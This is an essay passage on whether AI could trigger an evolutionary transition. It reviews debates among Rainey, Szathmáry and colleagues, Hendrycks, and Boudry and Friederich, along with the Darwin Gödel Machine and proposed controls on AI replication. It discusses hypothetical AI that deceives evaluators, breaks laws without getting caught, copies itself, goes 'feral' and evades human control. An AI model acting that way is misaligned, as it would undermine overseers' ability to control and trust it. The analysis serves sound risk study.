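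Unequal generation times do not rule out a union. Some insects carry bacteria that multiply many times within one host's life, yet the two evolve together because the bacteria pass only from mother to offspring. An AI is not bound to a family in this way if its maker can replace it at any time. This seems to me a more serious problem for inherited AI than the comparison with hammers.

Companies could copy themselves much faster. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI, its owners could copy the AI to a new site, recruit staff and so create a descendant that resembled the original. He credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with ideas about how business structures might suit this process. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating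 Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that businesses seldom replicate today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure are so expensive, and that AI agents could soon make both cheap. Businesses that failed to acquire enough resources could not copy themselves, so selection would favour the more successful designs.

This is the best answer so far to the objection that human groups leave no offspring, but it is entirely theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary. Franchises already copy their recipes, manuals and training, so AI might only speed up that copying. If a head office updates every branch at once, the branches are more like parts of one growing body than competing offspring.

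The case for a composite individual is weaker on the human side. Employees' children do not join the descendant company, which hires strangers instead, and employees can have children whether or not the company survives. The evolving unit would be mainly the AI and the routines it carries, with people as a resource the company needs. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep workers according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

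### The position of the mitochondria

In 2025 the two biologists did not seem very troubled by the prospect of losing autonomy. Hochberg told Rainey's institute that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts had also lost their independence in past transitions, which had produced more stable forms of life. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they found it hard to predict whether the change would be adaptive and wanted people to steer it to keep human agency.

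*Autogenic transitions in individuality* is more ominous. One of the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which works under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the human-AI composite would favour whatever arrangement made it succeed.

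Keeping the reproductive role would not necessarily protect humans either. A honeybee queen lays nearly all of her colony's eggs, but the workers decide when to raise her replacement.

The comparison shows that the partner which starts a union need not control it, but it is little guide to how likely that is for people. Mitochondria lost their independence along with their genes and cannot get it back. People could hand over decisions to AI much sooner, without any genetic change, but they could also take them back for as long as they kept the skills and institutions to do so. People could also become just as subordinate without an evolutionary transition, because an AI that never reproduced could still come to coordinate most human affairs.

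### Shared reproduction without a shared mind

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a published response to the 2025 article, argues that merging into a single mind would be a separate development from becoming one evolutionary individual. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. A person and an AI could also think together more and more closely without ever forming a unit that selection acts on.

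Shi distinguishes five degrees of integration. At the lowest, a person could give up the AI without changing any mental habits. At the second, which is common today, the AI organises or retrieves information for a person who still sets the goals. At the third, the two develop stable two-way routines, which are now emerging. At the fourth, they share records that make each partner's future behaviour depend on their common history, and some AI agents may already do this with their users. At the highest, the two would jointly maintain and revise the same memories of events and use them across many kinds of thinking. Shi finds no evident that any human–AI pair has reached this degree. Dependence alone would not be enough, since a driver may be lost without a navigation system even though it is only an outside aid.

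Shi also proposes tests for the highest degree. A person's recollections should change the AI's record, and what the AI retrieves should measurably change what the person later remembers or infers. The shared memories should carry over from conversation into planning and emotion.

Shi offers this as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg's argument. It does not challenge their evolutionary claim, but it separates that claim from the more hopeful idea of a partnership of minds. Shi's highest degree requires the shared memories to serve human goals and remain open to human correction. A composite in which people had become like the mitochondria in a cell would not meet that requirement, even if it reproduced successfully.

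## The view that self-replicating AI could begin a transition of its own

An AI that could copy itself would not need to join with people to evolve. Szathmáry, who helped create the original framework, warned about this possibility in April 2026 in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. He wrote the *PNAS* article with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon.

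Müller, Steels and Szathmáry care more about when AI will be able to evolve greater complexity than about when it will match or exceed human intelligence, which is the question most writers on AI risk ask. They think AI could become dangerous well before it outsmarts anyone. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a virus that has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of the researchers' examples, cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the Earth hostile to earlier microbes. An AI that copied itself efficiently could similarly harm people by using up resources they need.

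### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Much of this debate goes back to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI will meet all the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt AI to different jobs, so the population varies. Developers copy, modify or imitate earlier systems, so traits persist. Some systems spread more than others because they are more useful, or merely seem so. Hendrycks does not think AI has to reproduce in any strict sense, because even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures and data that worked before.

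Hendrycks expects competition to favour unpleasant traits. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent merely not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will adopt agents like it. Hendrycks calls such an agent selfish because it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. One careful developer cannot solve the problem, since less careful ones may outcompete it.

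In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the conditions for natural selection are too weak to support this conclusion. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for applying Darwinism to AI, helps to show why. If copies are exact, the average value of a trait z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

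In an invented example, 10 of 100 AI agents deceive their users. If customers order three copies of each deceptive agent and two of each honest one, the deceptive share rises from 10 per cent to 30 in 210, or about 14 per cent. If customers discover the deception and order only one copy of each deceptive agent, the share falls to 10 in 190, or about 5 per cent. The population meets the conditions for natural selection in both cases, but which traits spread depends on what customers notice and reward.

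Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build, change and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could do the same with AI. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect AI to be selfish by default unless it "goes feral" and copies itself without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI would be gravely dangerous.

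They also doubt that commercial competition must erode safety, since aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. Aviation also differs from AI because everyone notices a plane crash, and the people most at risk are the passengers who chose the airline. If an AI's deceptions go unnoticed, or harm people who never chose to use it, as they may, customers have much less reason to select against them.

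### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw almost the same distinction under different names. In their breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. They expect selfish behaviour by default only in the ecosystem scenario, and consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe.

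Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time without anyone scoring them. Parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts became resistant, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, followed by cheats that exploited them. In a later system, Avida, researchers rewarded programs for solving logic problems, but conflict between hosts and parasites still drove much of the evolution. Rewarding self-copying programs for solving problems therefore does not rule out parasitism among them.

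*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that is much closer to current AI. The system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and a way of working. Only the program changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads records of its own tests, chooses an improvement and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and keeps it if it can still edit code.

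The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. One useful change let agents view and edit part of a file instead of all of it. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving their successors.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see systems like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because people chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' description supports him, since the machine cannot alter its rule for picking parents and ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that some other systems, such as Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves. That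 gives them more control over how new variants arise, but not necessarily over which ones survive.

The danger would come from a system that could both control its own reproduction and write useful software. Tierra's programs could do little besides control their own reproduction, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can write useful software but do not control which of them reproduce.

### Why AI could evolve faster than life

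Living things mostly have to wait for random mutations and cannot write what they learn into their genes, whereas AI can pass on what it learns. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child starts with whatever its parent worked out. Developers can also pass on what a model has learned through small add-ons called adapters, or by merging the parameters of two models.

AI could also borrow existing abilities, much as bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria and cancers exploit developmental programs already in the genome. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for them in public libraries.

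The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that improvements can move between systems. Its best agent evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model into the evolved program, it solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 19 per cent when the same model ran in the original program. The machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents, whereas Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within minutes. Even if an AI can make a change quickly, testing whether the change helps takes time.

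Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing and deliberate redesign make evolution less Darwinian, because lineages become tangled and foresight replaces much of the trial and error. Borrowing code also doesn't explain where an AI's aim to survive came from, since an AI that looks for code to help it survive already has that aim. A person could supply it by telling an agent to keep itself running. Selection could then favor the agents that did so most successfully.

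### Whether it would be a major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of a major transition in current AI, according to The Brighter Side of News. Systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merges are changing how they inherit traits, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. But they say AI has yet to cross two thresholds. It cannot maintain itself without people, and the policies of those who deploy it still limit open-ended evolution.

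The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks is not persuaded by the signs because, he argues in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He thinks an entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify as a major transition, and so would a symbiosis of humans and machines that creates a new kind of individual, much as Rainey proposes.

Brooks is right about the signs, and the individuality criterion strengthens his objection. AI systems that copied themselves and varied would be evolutionary individuals, as bacteria are, but to make a transition they would have to form groups that reproduce as wholes. Teams of agents come closer to this than human societies do, because a developer can copy an entire team with its instructions and tools. But the developer can just as easily copy one member and put it in another team, so the members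 have not lost their independence.

Self-replicating AI, as a new realm of life, would fit the information criterion better than the criterion that a larger individual forms. Digital copying is decades old, but until now people have decided what to copy and have kept the computers running. If software did both, digital information would have lineages of its own for the first time. That change would be a good candidate for a major transition even without a larger individual.

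### How close AI is to going feral

All the participants agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry thinks current techniques are nowhere near it, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think they are getting perilously close.

They argue that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, but no one has central control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding, even when a criminal with bad intentions selects an AI for attacks. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without a common plan, and their different tastes pulled the breeds in different directions.

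Boudry is right that this selection is not blind, but having many selectors protects people only if they favour different traits. Holding attention, for example, helps sell products, spread propaganda and keep subscribers, so people with no common purpose may all favour it. Such a trait can spread even if AI remains under human control.

A second dispute is whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Breeders have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control, such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this closes the gap in intelligence that keeps people in charge. Boudry points out that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control, which shows that skill does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But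 a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no way to resist its owner. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has abilities that would help it evade control if it ever acquired a reason to, and developers keep selecting for those abilities.

Boudry also rejects the claim that AI already deceives people in a way that should worry an evolutionist. He argues that language models learn from human writing, so they produce scheming in stories about rogue AI and declarations of love in romantic ones. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a deceptive moth's genes spread when its disguise works, whereas a deployed model gains nothing from fooling anyone. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems. But a moth's genes are also only parts of it, and the definition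 of evolvable AI includes systems whose parts evolve. If a training procedure produces models that fool their evaluators, developers may well keep using it.

Boudry replies that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. Retraining works only for the deception they catch. Still, nobody in this exchange has presented what Boudry asks for, a case in which deceptive AI outcompeted honest AI over many generations.

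If AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe. He accepts that imperfect control would favour the strains best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he argues that defenders also adapt, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI could help to hunt down feral AI.

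*The Selfish Machine?* gives a good reason to doubt this precedent. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because the viruses copy themselves but have no source of new variation, so human programmers usually have to write the next version. Evolvable AI would generate its own variation. The comparison with parasites is not much better, since a parasite needs its host alive, while an AI that needed only electricity and computers would compete with humans. Boudry notes in a footnote that humans drove several large mammals to extinction, but adds that feral AI would face capable, domesticated AI as well as people.

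### Precaution and control

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter to *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even a breeder scenario could go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex AI behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. But 10,000 independent tests would have about a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. A breeder who missed such a rare fault would have had one bad dog, but a popular AI may run millions of times a day, so the failure could occur daily.

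They say that the origin of AI deception matters less than the leverage it gives AI over people. This is a good answer to Boudry's point about moths, since a false statement can persuade someone to give an AI access to a computer even if the deception did not evolve. They add that AI systems have already replicated themselves in tests, and that this replication, though not yet a result of evolution, could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

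The broadest argument from Müller and colleagues rests on the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

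This drops the condition that measures be cost-effective, and Boudry's reply is strongest here. He argues that opposition to nuclear power on precautionary grounds led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He accepts that a narrower principle might apply to irreversible catastrophes, but doubts that the experts who predict such catastrophes understand what it takes for a machine to have goals. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, so the appeal to precaution matters most for more burdensome measures, such as restrictions on open-weight models.

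Above all, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI to remain under central human control, which their press release says must be "absolute and complete". They would require human approval before an AI could deploy or host itself, and a review of adapters and merges, which they propose to treat as genetic material. They also want routine tests for deception. Complete control is hard to imagine for models that people have already downloaded. They warn that partial control would select for AIs that escape it, but it could still leave fewer copies and fewer chances for a dangerous variant to arise.

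Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply such controls until they know which systems can evolve. They propose an assessment of five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist
- how new variants arise
- what rewards or pressures select among them
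- what access it has to browsers, cloud computers, robots and other outside resources

Developers of powerful agents would also have to record the ancestry of each version. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require each variant to carry a signature that its developer can revoke.

These rules are clearer than a general call for control, but Rana and Singh do not explain how to use the five properties to judge whether a system can evolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has inheritance, variation and selection, and it creates new agents in every round. It remains in a breeder scenario because people set the tests and confine it to a sandbox. An assessment that only counted properties would miss this difference, which matters most to both sides.
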